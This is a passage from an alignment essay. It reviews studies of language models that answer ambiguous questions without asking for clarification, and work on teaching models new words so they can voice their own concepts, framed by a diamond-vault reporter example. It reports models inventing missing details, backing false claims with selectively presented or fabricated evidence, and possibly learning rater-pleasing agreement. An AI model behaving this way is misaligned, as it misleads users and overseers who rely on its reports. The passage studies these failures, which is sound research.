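Su and Cardie found a similar gap for ambiguity. They gave ten older models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognized roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. When simply asked the question, the models almost always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

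"Knowing" may again be too strong a word, because most of the models were noticeably worse at recognizing unambiguous questions than ambiguous ones, especially without background passages. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognize 100% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognizing about 90% of the unambiguous questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia improved their answers but made them ask for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that the question is answerable. A reporter with access to a capable predictor could behave the same way. The more it has worked out about a stone of kind A, the more readily it may answer about that stone without mentioning kind B.

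Some models have hedged across several interpretations instead of finding out which one the asker meant, according to work cited in *XYBench* (2026). Models seem to ask for clarification less often. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that on one earlier benchmark, ten models asked too few clarifying questions and got worse as conversations grew longer. On another, models using software tools tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

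*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores the whole exchange, including whether the model asks a question, what it asks, how it uses the reply, and when it stops. This tests a reporter more fairly than scoring the question alone, because "Which diamond do you mean?" is useless to an owner who has never heard that there are two kinds of diamond.

### Does approval reward going along?

Companies commonly train language models on people's judgments of which replies are better. If raters prefer direct answers over corrections or clarifying questions, this training would teach models to answer directly even when a question's assumption is false or ambiguous. Su and Cardie make this argument but don't test it.

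Sathyanathan and colleagues offer indirect evidence from their reading of 240 cases in which two reasoning models supported false claims. The models' written reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of the cases and showed them presenting evidence selectively or misrepresenting facts in 43%. In about 12%, the models fabricated evidence, almost always when the query requested an article. The researchers suggest that the models treat agreement as what the user wants. That explanation fits the cases, but a model could also learn to write one-sided articles from those in its training text, without feedback from raters.

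*When and What to Ask* (2026) reports that training with explicit criteria for clarification improved both the questions and the final answers. Changing the reward can therefore change the behaviour, but this result doesn't show what caused the failure. Arena cites the large differences between companies as a sign that training choices matter, although it can't identify which ones. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on ratings from people who know that a premise is false, and another on ratings from people who believe it. The second group is more relevant to the vault, because a reporter can learn its raters' mistakes about diamonds even when the raters are careful.

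### New words for a model's distinctions

These tests rely on facts and distinctions that people have already put into words. A model can learn from human text that Venus has no moon and that several actresses have played Annie. The tests therefore measure whether the model gives the right kind of reply, but not whether it could do so if its ontology differed from ours. If the vault's predictor distinguished two kinds of stone that nobody had described, the reporter would also have to find a way to explain the difference to the owner.

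Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words, because reusing an old word encourages people to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Each training example contains a request that uses the new word, a reply to prefer and a reply to avoid. The word comes to stand for whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the others.

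Some of their words convey a human concept to the model. One stood for diversity, and they tested it by having a model repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, the model favored 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Adding the word made the guesses much more varied.

Another word was meant to convey one of the model's concepts to people. The language model Gemma wrote several replies to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. When they asked for replies that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8, only slightly higher than the 3.2 it gave "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused to give one, so refusals seem to be among the replies it scores low.

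In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma seven new words for such things as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence replies. On average, each word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual replies and the training examples.

They then asked Gemma what the words meant. To check its explanations, they replaced the new word in a request with the explanation and measured the replies again, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Long descriptions, which another model summarized from Gemma's answers, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first one-word synonym closed 25%.

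The check is useful because a synonym can work even when it looks like a mistake. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence replies. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap (27.1 / 41.7). It also shortened the replies of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such expressions machine-only synonyms.

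If the predictor distinguished stones A and B, trainers could use the same method to name each kind and ask for a description of the difference. Even before anyone had fully described it, the reporter could use the names to keep the two kinds apart, as it did with mined and laboratory-grown stones.

Training the names, however, requires examples already sorted into A and B. Trainers could sort them by the predictor's internal activity, but they would need to know which activity to look at. The words in these experiments also described how a reply should read, not what exists in the world. The word closest to a machine's own distinction referred to replies to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. With this word, 66.7% of the small model's replies met the standard, compared with 28.1% when the researchers put examples in the request. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language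 Models*, Hewitt's summary of this work, says that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

Plug-in evaluation also tests whether a description works on a model. The description "lack" passed that test, although it would tell a person nothing. More encouragingly, four top grandmasters in one experiment learned concepts that researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. In the vault example, trainers could give the owner the reporter's description of the two kinds of stone, let her sort some new stones, and compare her piles with the predictor's.
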